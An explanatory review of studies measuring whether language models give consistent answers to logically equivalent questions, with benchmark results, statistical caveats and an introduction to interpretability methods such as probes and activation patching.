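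A *surface-only rewrite* shows how much rewording alone affects the model's answers. Gu and Chen used the passive voice, turning "Is the ground wet?" into "Is the ground made wet?". GPT-5.4-mini's joint accuracy was 98.7% on the passive versions and 72.4% on the contrapositive ones, which suggests that rewording alone does not explain the lower contrapositive score. The control is imperfect because a contrapositive changes more of the text than a switch to the passive does, and because some of the "passive" items are not passive, such as one that asks whether the statement "cats are mammals" is accurate.

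To control for difficulty, Liu and colleagues compared rewrites of the same problem with each other. One version of each problem used material implication throughout, and another mixed several rules. Both are harder to read than the original, but Qwen3-Next-80B still gave different answers to them on 19.2% of problems. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model fails to recognise equivalence and is not merely struggling with harder text. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion, because it removes only the flips that a gap in accuracy makes unavoidable. A model that finds both versions equally hard may still make errors on different problems in each. Qwen3-Next-80B was right on 66.9% of the mixed versions. If it had been equally accurate on the material implication versions and its errors had been independent, its two answers would have differed on at least 44% of problems.

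Liu and colleagues also looked at the *direction* of flips. Between the same two kinds of rewrite, 12.5% of the answers of OpenAI's o3 went from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. They argue that if difficulty were responsible, flips from right to wrong would dominate. But if both figures are shares of all items, the difference between them must equal the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{(right to wrong)} - \text{(wrong to right)} = p - q$$

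The near-symmetry therefore shows only that the two rewrites were about equally hard. The 10.8% is more informative, because added difficulty would rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one unless the model was guessing.

Readers also need to check what each percentage is a share of. Faghih and colleagues report flips from right to wrong as a share of the answers that were right, and flips from wrong to right as a share of those that were wrong. In the example with independent errors, those shares are 25% and 75%, even though there are more than six times as many flips from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

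### The model that always says yes

A model that answers Yes regardless of the question has a flip rate of zero on equivalent pairs. Its kappa on correctness is 1, provided the correct answers include both Yes and No, because it gets both versions of each question right or both wrong. If Yes is the correct answer to 80% of the questions, its joint accuracy is also 80%.

*Answer-reversing items* expose it. If the model says Yes to both "Is it true that the ground is wet?" and "Is it false that the ground is wet?", it has contradicted itself, and it will do so on every such pair. The same items also detect a partial lean. Suppose a model guesses, saying Yes with probability $b$ whatever the question. It contradicts itself at these rates:

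$$\text{equivalent pairs: } 2b(1-b) \qquad \text{reversing pairs: } b^2 + (1-b)^2$$

A model that guesses Yes 90% of the time, regardless of the question, will on average score 18% on pairs of questions that should get different answers and 82% on pairs that should get the same answer. The two scores always add up to 100%, so a bias toward Yes or No doesn't help a guesser on a test with equal numbers of each kind of pair.

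Such biases are common. Survey researchers use the term *acquiescence bias* for people's tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for it using more than 37,000 question variations. In English, the models tended to answer No instead. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that some current models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. A yes-bias could also explain the two "true" answers in Cheng and colleagues' albatross example.

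A model may also fail a reversed item because it mishandles the added "not", which is a different fault from response bias. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) separated the two in personality questionnaires, where agreeing with some statements raises the score for a trait and agreeing with others lowers it. The apparent consistency of the 56 models came mostly from response bias. For one large questionnaire, the result barely changed when the analysis dropped reversed statements that contained a negation.

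Reversing items do not always detect a model that gives the same answer to every question. In Gu and Chen's test, a question whose correct answer is "Cannot be determined" still has that answer after they negate it. A model that always said "Cannot be determined" would pass every family of questions with that correct answer, and only families with other correct answers would show that its answer never changes.

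Real models can show a milder form of the same pattern. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy with their consistency, measured as the share of answers that stayed the same when the question was paraphrased. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, the correlation was −0.51, so the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent.

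### Metamorphic testing

Checking for flips is a case of *metamorphic testing*, a method from software engineering. Ordinary testing needs an *oracle*, a way of knowing the correct output for each input. Working out correct outputs by hand is slow, and for some programs nobody can do it. Metamorphic testing instead compares the outputs for inputs that have a known relation. For example, a program that calculates sines should return the same value for $x$ and $\pi - x$. If it doesn't, the tester can tell it has a bug without knowing the correct value. Fluri and colleagues' checks on rotated chess positions work the same way.

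In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a metamorphic test for logical reasoning. They start with a problem written both in English and as formulas, and change the formulas by a rule that preserves the correct answer. A language model translates the changed formulas back into English. They then give the two English versions to the model under test in separate prompts and compare its answers.

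Changing formulas is safer than editing English, because replacing a word in an English sentence can change what follows from it. "My car has four wheels" implies that the speaker owns a car, but "My vehicle has four wheels" does not, so a model is right to change its answer when a tester replaces "car" with the broader word "vehicle".

Some of the 20 relations go beyond logical equivalence. One replaces every predicate with a meaningless label, so that "All social media applications have chat features or video features" becomes "All objects with property P have property Q or property R". The two sentences mean different things, but validity depends only on logical form, so the correct answer stays the same. Other relations duplicate a premise, add an irrelevant one, or attach an obvious falsehood to the conclusion with "or", such as "or five times five equals one".

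Because the check doesn't use an answer key, it misses repeated mistakes. Zhou and colleagues used the benchmarks' labels to estimate how many it missed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer to both versions in 16.4% of pairs, which was 22% of the pairs that passed the check.

### Faults in the test itself

Wrong labels can make a good model look inconsistent. If each label in a family of five has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a perfect model will score about 95.1%. Gu and Chen checked all 350 original questions by hand before writing the reformulations, and then checked the families, but they did not measure how often separate reviewers agreed.

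Measuring the flip rate requires no answer labels, but the paired questions must be equivalent. Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases with two models, then had people judge about 1,250 of the pairs. Depending on the dataset, the judges agreed that 92–98% of the pairs had exactly the same meaning. The remaining 2–8% could produce a low flip rate by themselves, but not the highest rates in the study. The conclusions also held when they applied a stricter filter.

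Zhou and colleagues audited 360 of the 4,613 contradictions they had found. GPT-5.4 flagged 54 for a possible change of meaning, and people checked those and confirmed 4. In one more case, the software had misread the model's answer, so 5 of the 360, or about 1.4%, were false alarms. That estimate is probably somewhat low, because any change of meaning that GPT-5.4 missed counted as a genuine contradiction.

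Such misreadings arise because testers use software to extract each answer from the model's reply. Gu and Chen's program looks for a line beginning "Answer:" and, if there isn't one, searches the last three sentences. It could not interpret 5 of the 1,750 replies from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. That is only 0.3% of replies, but a single unreadable reply makes a whole family fail, so those five could have lowered Gemini's family consistency by up to 1.4 percentage points.

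Consistency scoring needs to treat abstentions separately. In a logic test, "Cannot be determined" contradicts "Yes" because it is a claim about what the premises imply, whereas "I don't know" makes no such claim. Faghih and colleagues give replies that don't attempt an answer their own label, but they still count a switch to or from that label as a change. On a set of factual questions, GPT-3.5's label for the original wording differed from its majority label across wordings in 21.8% of cases. It was correct on 9.1% of the originals and on 6.8% by majority, so at most 15.9% of cases can be changes to or from a correct answer. The remaining changes, at least 5.9% of cases, must be switches between a wrong answer and no answer, which are not contradictions.

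Abstentions can also raise doubts about the labels. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of Gu and Chen's 250 questions about quantifiers. Gu and Chen marked all 119 answers wrong and attribute them to excessive caution about valid inferences. But if any of those questions depend on inferring "some" from "all", the model's answer to them is correct in modern logic.

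Gu and Chen generated their questions from templates, which let them control the logic but produced English that few people would write. Some questions have three stacked negations. Gu and Chen warn that their results may not carry over to natural language. Templated questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions, because a model that misreads one template may fail every question built from it.

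Sample size limits precision even when the questions are independent. The usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ items is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency of 60.3% on 350 families has a margin of error of ±5.1 percentage points. A score of 50% on one of the test's seven categories, which have 50 families each, has a margin of ±13.9 points. Zhou and colleagues sampled at least 400 pairs for each main group of relations because 385 are enough to guarantee a margin of ±5 points. A margin of ±1 point would take about 9,600 pairs.

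The formula fails for perfect scores because it gives a margin of zero, yet a model that fails 5.8% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 50 families right in a row. Kappa needs a different method. Geirhos and colleagues simulated pairs of independent answerers many times and recorded how much kappa varied by chance. They warn that many publications instead use an interval of Cohen's that later statisticians showed to be wrong.

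## How consistent are recent models on equivalent logical questions?

Recent models are almost perfectly consistent on some tests but contradict themselves on more than a quarter of items on others. Even the same model can do well on one test and badly on another. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, got every version right in 96.9% of Gu and Chen's question families, but gave contradictory answers on 22.1% of Zhou and colleagues' pairs of equivalent problems. The tests differ in how hard the problems are, what the testers rewrite and how they score the answers.

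### Short questions with one change

Gu and Chen's test, CRTBench, has 1,750 short questions in 350 families of five, spread evenly over seven categories, such as syllogisms, nested negations and common fallacies. In April 2026 they gave these questions to five models and asked them to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". They tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini twice each, once with *reasoning effort* set to "none" (the default) and once with it set to "high". This setting controls how much intermediate reasoning a model produces before it replies.

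| Model (all figures in %) | Originals right | Whole family right | Contra-positive | Double negation | Negated question | Passive voice | De Morgan | Quantifier rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 | 100 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 100 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 100 | 91.7 |
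| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 | 100 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 | 100 | 83.1 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 100 | 90.0 |

The last six columns each cover one kind of reformulation. Gu and Chen describe them as the share of families in which the model got both the original and that reformulation right. That cannot be correct, because GPT-5.4 at high effort got only 92.9% of the originals right but has a figure of 95.4% for double negation, which every family includes. The figures make more sense as agreement, meaning how often the model's answer to the reformulation matched what its answer to the original implied. The two readings differ by less than two percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini at its default setting, which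 missed only 1.1% of the originals.

On the agreement reading, GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent with its original answer about 163 times, including about 80 times on contrapositives, 54 on double negations and only 4 on passive versions. Gu and Chen conclude that logical changes cause inconsistency and surface rewording does not. That describes GPT-5.4-mini well, but not every model in the table. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on passive versions than on contrapositives, double negations or negated questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally badly on passive versions, contrapositives and double negations.

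The "contrapositive" label also includes questions that don't test contraposition. In the nested-negation category, the original question "Is it true that cats are mammals?" has no conditional to contrapose. Its "contrapositive" is "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?", which tests whether the model can handle a negation and the word "incorrect". The 72.4% therefore doesn't measure only how well GPT-5.4-mini handles contraposition.

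The test can't reliably rank the three models in the middle, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because with 350 families a score near 87% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. It does show that o4-mini did better than all three, and that GPT-5.4-mini did much worse at its default setting.

### Why more reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 overall

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency by 25 points but did not change GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4 failed 47 families at each setting, though mostly different ones.

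| Category (50 families each) | Families failed, no reasoning | Families failed, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 25 | 3 |
| Conditional fallacies | 8 | 1 |
| Propositional logic | 7 | 0 |
| Quantifier reasoning | 4 | 40 |
| Syllogisms | 3 | 3 |
| De Morgan's laws | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-hop inference | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **47** | **47** |

With reasoning, the model was consistent on 36 more families across three categories but on 36 fewer in the quantifier category. Outside the quantifier category, its family consistency rose from 85.7% to 97.7%.

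At high effort, GPT-5.4's only errors on the 250 quantifier questions were replies of "Cannot be determined", which it gave 119 times. It gave this reply most often on double negations (38 of 50), but also on 24 of the 50 original questions. Without reasoning, it gave this reply only 5 times.

Gu and Chen attribute these replies to excessive caution, but some may be defensible, because "some" does not follow from "all" in modern logic, as it does in traditional logic. Their paper doesn't include any of its quantifier questions, so readers cannot tell from it how many depend on which logic is used.

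But the convention cannot make the model consistent. If the original question has no determinate answer, neither do its equivalent reformulations or its negation, so the model should have answered "Cannot be determined" to all five versions. It gave that answer 119 times across 40 families. Since each of these families received it at least once, at most 19 could have received it all five times. In at least 21 families, then, GPT-5.4 said that one version could not be determined but gave a definite answer to another.

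Telling the models to think step by step had almost no effect. GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency rose only from 60.3% to 61.7%, and GPT-5.4's did not change at either reasoning-effort setting. Gu and Chen infer that the gap reflects the models' capabilities rather than the prompt. But GPT-5.4-mini is the same model at both effort settings, so its low default score partly reflects how much it reasons before answering.

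### Inferences from "all" to "some"

One study that does report results by type of inference suggests that the choice of convention matters. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in *Immediate Inference* on conclusions that follow from a single statement of the form "All S are P", "No S are P", "Some S are P" or "Some S are not P". Their benchmark has 5,284 items, with terms drawn largely from Wikidata, a public database. In one task, the model is told that one of these statements is true and decides whether another with the same terms is true, false or undetermined. The answer key follows traditional logic.

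OpenAI's o3 scored at least 98.8% on eight of the twelve possible inferences. It did badly on the four that are valid only if some S exists.

| Statement known to be true | Statement to judge | Traditional answer | Modern answer | o3's score | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All S are P | Some S are P | True | Undetermined | 38.0% | 100% |
| All S are P | No S are P | False | Undetermined | 22.8% | 100% |
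| No S are P | Some S are not P | True | Undetermined | 28.6% | 100% |
| No S are P | All S are P | False | Undetermined | 35.6% | 100% |

Jiang and colleagues take results like these as evidence that models switch between structural reasoning and matching surface patterns. A simpler explanation for o3's results is that it usually followed the modern convention. The instructions in this setting did not define the inferences, and anyone who always followed that convention would have scored zero on all four rows.

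However, o3 did not follow that convention in every task. Jiang and colleagues also had models carry out the named operations of traditional logic, including *conversion*, which swaps the two terms of a statement. Traditional logic converts "All S are P" to "Some P are S", although this inference also requires some S to exist. The model scored 96.8% on this conversion, perhaps because the name of the operation cued the traditional rule. It seems to have used different conventions in different tasks, which is inconsistent whichever convention is right.

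Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.4% on these operations overall but only 10.0% on one of them, the *contraposition* of "No S are P". Swapping and negating the terms gives "No non-P are non-S", which does not follow, so the answer key marks the operation as invalid. For example, "No birds are mammals" is true, but "No non-mammals are non-birds" is false because a stone is neither a mammal nor a bird. A weaker statement, "Some non-mammals are not non-birds", does follow if birds exist, and some traditional textbooks accept it as the contrapositive. If Gemini gave that answer, it was assuming that the subject class has members, an assumption the answer key also uses for conversion.

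Other answers are wrong under any convention. If some S are not P, then whether no S are P is "undetermined", but GPT-4.1 answered this correctly only 14.1% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on all four inferences whose correct answer is "undetermined". On the named operations, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 60%, and the four open models scored between 16% and 44%.

Jiang and colleagues argue that these elementary inferences are a foundation for harder reasoning. The eight models' scores on these inferences had a rank correlation of 0.98 with their scores on LogiQA, a general reasoning test. But larger and better-trained models tend to do better at everything, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a common underlying ability could explain such results.

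### Longer problems

Models do much worse when they have to combine several rewritten premises. Liu and colleagues tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B on problems that require chaining several rules together. For the mixed version of each problem, their software picked a replacement rule at random at each step. Accuracy fell by as much as 20 percentage points, and between 21.1% and 37.5% of answers changed.

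These rates are high even though the rules are familiar. Every model in the CRTBench table except Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100% on De Morgan's laws, one of the three kinds of rule Liu and colleagues used. A model can apparently apply a law correctly in a short question but fail to follow an argument when several of its premises take an unusual form.

Randomness explains some of the changes. Liu and colleagues report that flip rates exceeded the run-to-run baseline by about 20 points for all three models. For the model with the 37.5% flip rate, that implies a baseline of roughly 17%, meaning it would change its answer about one time in six when asked an identical question again. Lost accuracy explains more, since a 20-point drop means that at least 20% of answers changed.

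Liu and colleagues also put the replacement rules in the prompt, with formulas and advice on when to use each one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy on the mixed problems rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, while Qwen3-Next-80B's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%. Jiang and colleagues found that definitions and worked examples raised the contraposition scores of mid-sized models (about 70 billion parameters) by 74 points but lowered those of the leading commercial models by 5. The mid-sized models may not have known what "contraposition" meant, whereas Liu and colleagues' problems never require a model to name or perform an operation.

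Zhou and colleagues covered more kinds of rewrite. They generated 76,298 pairs of equivalent problems from three existing benchmarks (FOLIO, LogicNLI and ProverQA) and tested six models on a sample of 3,091 pairs. When told to think step by step, the models contradicted themselves on between 20.8% of pairs (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 29.4% (DeepSeek Reasoner), with GPT-5.2 at 26.8%. The rate depended heavily on which part of the problem had changed.

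| What changed | Example | Average contradiction rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | Adding "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% | 26.3–40.2% |
| Names | "Social media applications" becomes "objects with property P" | 33.1% | 27.8–36.5% |
| The form of a statement | "If P then Q" becomes "not P or Q" | 24.8% | 21.4–27.9% |
| The set of premises | Reordering the premises or repeating one | 16.3% | 10.6–21.9% |

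The last row is a rough control, because reordering or repeating premises leaves each sentence unchanged. Answers still changed in about one pair in six, so some of the instability in the other rows probably has nothing to do with logical form either. Compared with this control, changing the form of a statement raised the rate of changed answers by 8.5 points on average, and changing the names or the conclusion raised it by about twice as much.

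Zhou and colleagues conclude from the effect of names that models rely on the meaning of words when they should rely on logical structure. In one case, a model correctly judged a conclusion about a text-summarisation program to be true, but answered "unknown" when abstract labels replaced the meaningful terms. The result for conclusions is harder to interpret because people rarely assert sentences like "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one", and a model might reject this one because it contains an obvious falsehood. Rejecting it is still a logical error, but the error may not arise in ordinary use.

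Most of these models contradicted themselves more often when told to think step by step. The contradiction rate rose for five models and stayed the same for o4-mini. DeepSeek Reasoner's rate rose the most, from 20.7% to 29.4%, but the share of pairs on which it got both answers right also rose, from 49.9% to 56.7%, and the share on which it gave the same wrong answer twice fell from 29.4% to 13.9%. A consistency check would have missed many of its original errors because the model repeated them, and correcting only one answer in such a pair creates a contradiction.

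Adding worked examples with their reasoning written out helped some models more. When Zhou and colleagues did this, DeepSeek Reasoner got both versions right on 69.8% of pairs, and its contradiction rate fell back to 20.5%. GPT-5.2's contradiction rate fell from 26.8% to 18.6%. But Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek Chat contradicted themselves more often than when they had neither examples nor an instruction to reason.

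### Sets of statements that must fit together

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* goes beyond pairs of equivalent questions. It introduces ConsistencyBench, which has 1,904 questions in 493 sets. The questions in a set constrain each other's answers. For example, a model that accepts two steps of an argument must also accept the conclusion that follows from them. Of the 18 models tested, GPT-4.1 did best, ahead of newer models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly, but its answers were consistent in only 46.7% of sets. Across all the models, the gap between these two scores ranged from 36 to 57 percentage points.

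*LogiConBench* (2026) instead measures whether a model can *recognise* consistency. Its software builds a network of logically related statements, picks two to five of them, works out which combinations of true and false are possible, and then turns the statements into English. The released collection has 280,000 samples, and 14 models were tested on random subsets.

In the easier task, a model is given the statements with a proposed set of truth values and must determine whether they contradict each other. GPT-5 was right about 90% of the time with two statements and 87.5% with five. In the harder task, the model must list every combination of truth values without contradiction. Five statements have 32 possible combinations, and an answer is wrong if it omits a valid one or includes an invalid one. GPT-5 had the best results, averaging 34% when given three worked examples with their reasoning.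 It got 50.5% of the three-statement problems right, but only 15.5% of those with five.

Those low scores reflect both the strict marking and the difficulty. GPT-5 scored between 0.71 and 0.83 on the *F1 score*, which gives partial credit for the combinations a model finds and where 1 is perfect. Some of the other models' scores are hard to interpret because the scoring software often couldn't read their replies. For Grok 4 Fast on two statements, the published results list no readable replies, yet also list 7.2% of answers as exactly right. GPT-4o scored 33% on the easier task with two statements, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It was wrong most of the time on both consistent and inconsistent sets, which suggests a problem with the format of its answers or its understanding of the instructions.

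A model can score low on the listing task without contradicting itself, just as someone who can't list every way in which five statements could be true together may still give consistent answers about each of them. Conversely, a model that can spot a contradiction when asked may not check its own answers for one. *LogiConBench* reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast both scored above 95% on older logical-consistency datasets, so a model's apparent reliability also depends on whether the test is hard enough to expose its errors.

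*InvariantBench*, by Wasi, Khan and colleagues, tested 15 models on 1,200 problems, each in four equivalent forms. Its 16 tasks cover several kinds of reasoning, not only formal logic. When the form changed, strong models lost between 1% and 5% of their accuracy and smaller ones lost more than 10 points. Yet most models were fully consistent on fewer than 5% of problems. The best systems were fully consistent on a little over 48%, compared with over 98% for people.

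### Why the reported gaps differ so much

Wasi and colleagues' figures show that the same experiment can yield a gap of a few points or of dozens, depending on whether it measures average accuracy or full consistency. Average accuracy barely changes if a model loses some questions under a new form and gains a similar number of others. But suppose a problem counts as fully consistent only when the model answers all four forms correctly. A model with 83% accuracy on every form and independent errors would lose no accuracy between forms, but would be fully consistent on only 47% of problems.

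The same arithmetic accounts for most of GPT-4.1's gap on ConsistencyBench. Its sets contain 3.9 questions on average. If a set counts as consistent only when every answer in it is right, independent errors at 83.0% accuracy would give

$$0.83^{3.9} \approx 0.48$$

or about 48%, close to the 46.7% it scored. So GPT-4.1's gap of 36 points doesn't require any special weakness in relating one question to another. It is about what one would expect from a model that gets one question in six wrong, more or less at random.

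GPT-5.4-mini has a similar gap of 38.6 points on CRTBench, partly because Gu and Chen compare its family score with its accuracy on the original questions, which were much easier for it than the reformulations. Its accuracy over all 1,750 questions is roughly 90%, which would make the gap about 30 points. The reformulations do matter here, because the model rarely failed until Gu and Chen changed the form of the question. On ConsistencyBench, the 83.0% already averages over every question in the sets, so we can't tell from it whether some forms were harder than others.

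The difficulty of the original problems explains much of the contrast in o4-mini's results. It got 98.6% of Gu and Chen's originals right but only 69.4% of Zhou and colleagues', and a model that makes very few errors will rarely contradict itself. If it had been equally accurate on Zhou and colleagues' rewritten problems and its errors on the two versions had been independent, it would have changed its answer on at least 42% of pairs. It changed its answer on only 22%, so its answers to the two versions were strongly related.

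On *LogiConBench*'s listing task, GPT-5's average rose from 34% to 58% when problems needed only short chains of reasoning. Shorter statements produced little improvement, which suggests that the number of logical steps matters more than the amount of text.

The last major factor is the model and its settings. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort changed its family consistency by more than the gap between GPT-5.4 and any other model at its default setting, except GPT-5.4-mini. A score is therefore hard to use if the setting isn't stated. Most of these results also come from models that were several months old when the studies appeared. The newest they name are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which Gu and Chen ran in April 2026. Later models need their own tests, particularly because more reasoning can fix one kind of inconsistency and introduce another, as it did in GPT-5.4's quantifier answers.

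## How do interpretability methods trace an answer to its cause?

A consistency test can show that GPT-5.4-mini contradicts itself on contrapositives, but not which part of its computation is responsible. To find that part, researchers read or change the values inside a model while it runs, which can show what information the values contain and what affects the answer. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so researchers mostly work on open models, such as GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) or Gemma-2-27B (27 billion), rather than commercial ones such as GPT-5.4.

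### Reading internal values

A *probe* is a small classifier that recovers a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. Suppose we want to know whether the vector at the end of a logic problem records that B is false. We run many problems through the model, save the vector $h$ at one layer each time, and choose weights $w$ and $b$ so that the following estimate matches the truth as closely as possible:

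$$P(\text{B is false}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The model itself doesn't change. If the probe succeeds on new problems, the information is present in the vector in a simple form.

A probe can also succeed by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this, in which researchers assign each word a random label and see whether the probe learns those labels too. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) used a similar control with shuffled labels. It also kept each question ("does X cause Y?") together with its reverse ("does Y cause X?") when splitting the data, so that a probe was never trained on one and tested on the other.

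Even a sound probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Causal Tongue-Tie* reports that models can encode which of two things causes the other and still fail to express it in their Yes or No answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between what probes could read and what affected the answer in an image model that counts objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the positions that showed the objects, but changing the values there did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing the values at those positions did affect the answer, although probes could barely read the count from them.

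The *logit lens* converts a middle layer's vector into token probabilities as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, norm is the model's final rescaling step, $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. If "False" is more probable than "True" at layer 20 but less probable at layer 30, a computation between those layers reversed their order.

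*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that the logit lens assumes middle layers represent a concept in the same direction as the last layer, which is often untrue. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) found that the logit lens decoded middle layers with only 5–8% accuracy, which a learned linear correction raised to 30–36%. The usual version of this correction, the *tuned lens*, is trained to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the final answer in place of an unspoken intermediate step.

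Barez and colleagues describe a newer alternative, the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how a small change in a middle vector would affect the final ones:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average runs over many prompts and over pairs of positions $t$ and $t'$, with $t'$ no earlier than $t$. The lens multiplies $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and decodes the result. It still works mainly with single tokens, so it may miss an idea that no single token expresses.

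*Sparse autoencoders* look for readable features without anyone naming them in advance. They approximate each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0$$

Researchers then label each direction $d_i$ by looking at the texts where its strength $f_i$ is high. They might label a feature "negation" if it is active whenever the text contains "not". But *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) stresses that activity alone does not establish that a feature contributes causally.

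*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) amplified three apparent reasoning features in Google's Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. The experiment was small, and the paper warns that steering results do not reliably show whether a feature encodes reasoning. Other evidence is mixed. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoder features do not consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that the features steer models much better when researchers choose their labels differently.

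### Removing a component

*Ablation* tests which parts of a model an answer depends on. Researchers replace a component's output with zeros (*zero ablation*) or with its average over many prompts (*mean ablation*) and see whether the answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a model.

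A drop in accuracy shows that the answer depended on the component, but not that the component performs logical reasoning. Removing a head that helps the model parse English would also lower its accuracy on logic questions. Either kind of ablation can push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so researchers usually remove the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison.

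Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because *backup heads* can take over when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. If the removed head had been adding 2 to a logit, the logit would fall by only 0.6.

### Patching one run into another

*Activation patching* is more precise because it replaces a value with the one that the same component produced on a different prompt. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use pairs such as this one:

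- **Clean prompt:** A is True, B is False, C = (not A or not B). C is
- **Corrupted prompt:** A is True, B is True, C = (not A or not B). C is

The correct answer is True for the clean prompt and False for the corrupted one. A patching experiment on this pair has three steps.

1. Run the clean prompt and save the model's internal values.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record its answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one value, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, with the one saved from the clean run.

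Chen and colleagues measure the result with the *probability difference*, which here is the probability of "True" minus the probability of "False". The numbers below are invented.

| Run | P(True) | P(False) | Probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Corrupted | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.6 |
| Corrupted, with one value patched | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

The patch raises the difference by 0.7. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 1.4, so the patch restores half of it:

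$$\frac{0.1 - (-0.6)}{0.8 - (-0.6)} = \frac{0.7}{1.4} = 0.5$$

This suggests that the patched vector carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts, which is whether B is true.

Researchers repeat the third step for every layer and position to map where that information travels. Patching at either end of the route restores the whole gap in any model, so only the route between them is informative. Patching the changed word before the first layer turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, and patching the last position after the final layer replaces the vector from which the model computes its answer.

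### What a patching result depends on

Patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Both prompts above contain "A is True" and the same formula, so the experiment can't reveal how the model processes those shared parts. Changing "or" to "and" in the formula would also change the answer from True to False, and patching between those two prompts would trace how the model handles the connective.

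The direction of the patch matters too. Copying clean values into the corrupted run (*denoising*) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying corrupted values into the clean run (*noising*) tests whether the original values were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these can give different results. Suppose that two heads feed a third component:

| The third component needs | Restore one head in the corrupted run | Corrupt one head in the clean run |
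|---|---|---|
| Both heads | Answer stays wrong | Answer becomes wrong |
| Either head | Answer recovers | Answer stays right |

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, treats an unchanged answer after denoising as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere. But in the top row, each head carries part of what the third component needs, so restoring only one head can leave the answer unchanged even though that head carries relevant information.

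The choice of measure can also change the result. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the two answers' logits, as do Zhang and Nanda (2023) in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Components add directly to logits, but their effect on a probability depends on its starting value. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 40 percentage points or by 1. In the example, the logit difference is 2.20 in the clean run, −1.39 in the corrupted run and 0.20 after patching, so by this measure the patch closes 44% of the gap.

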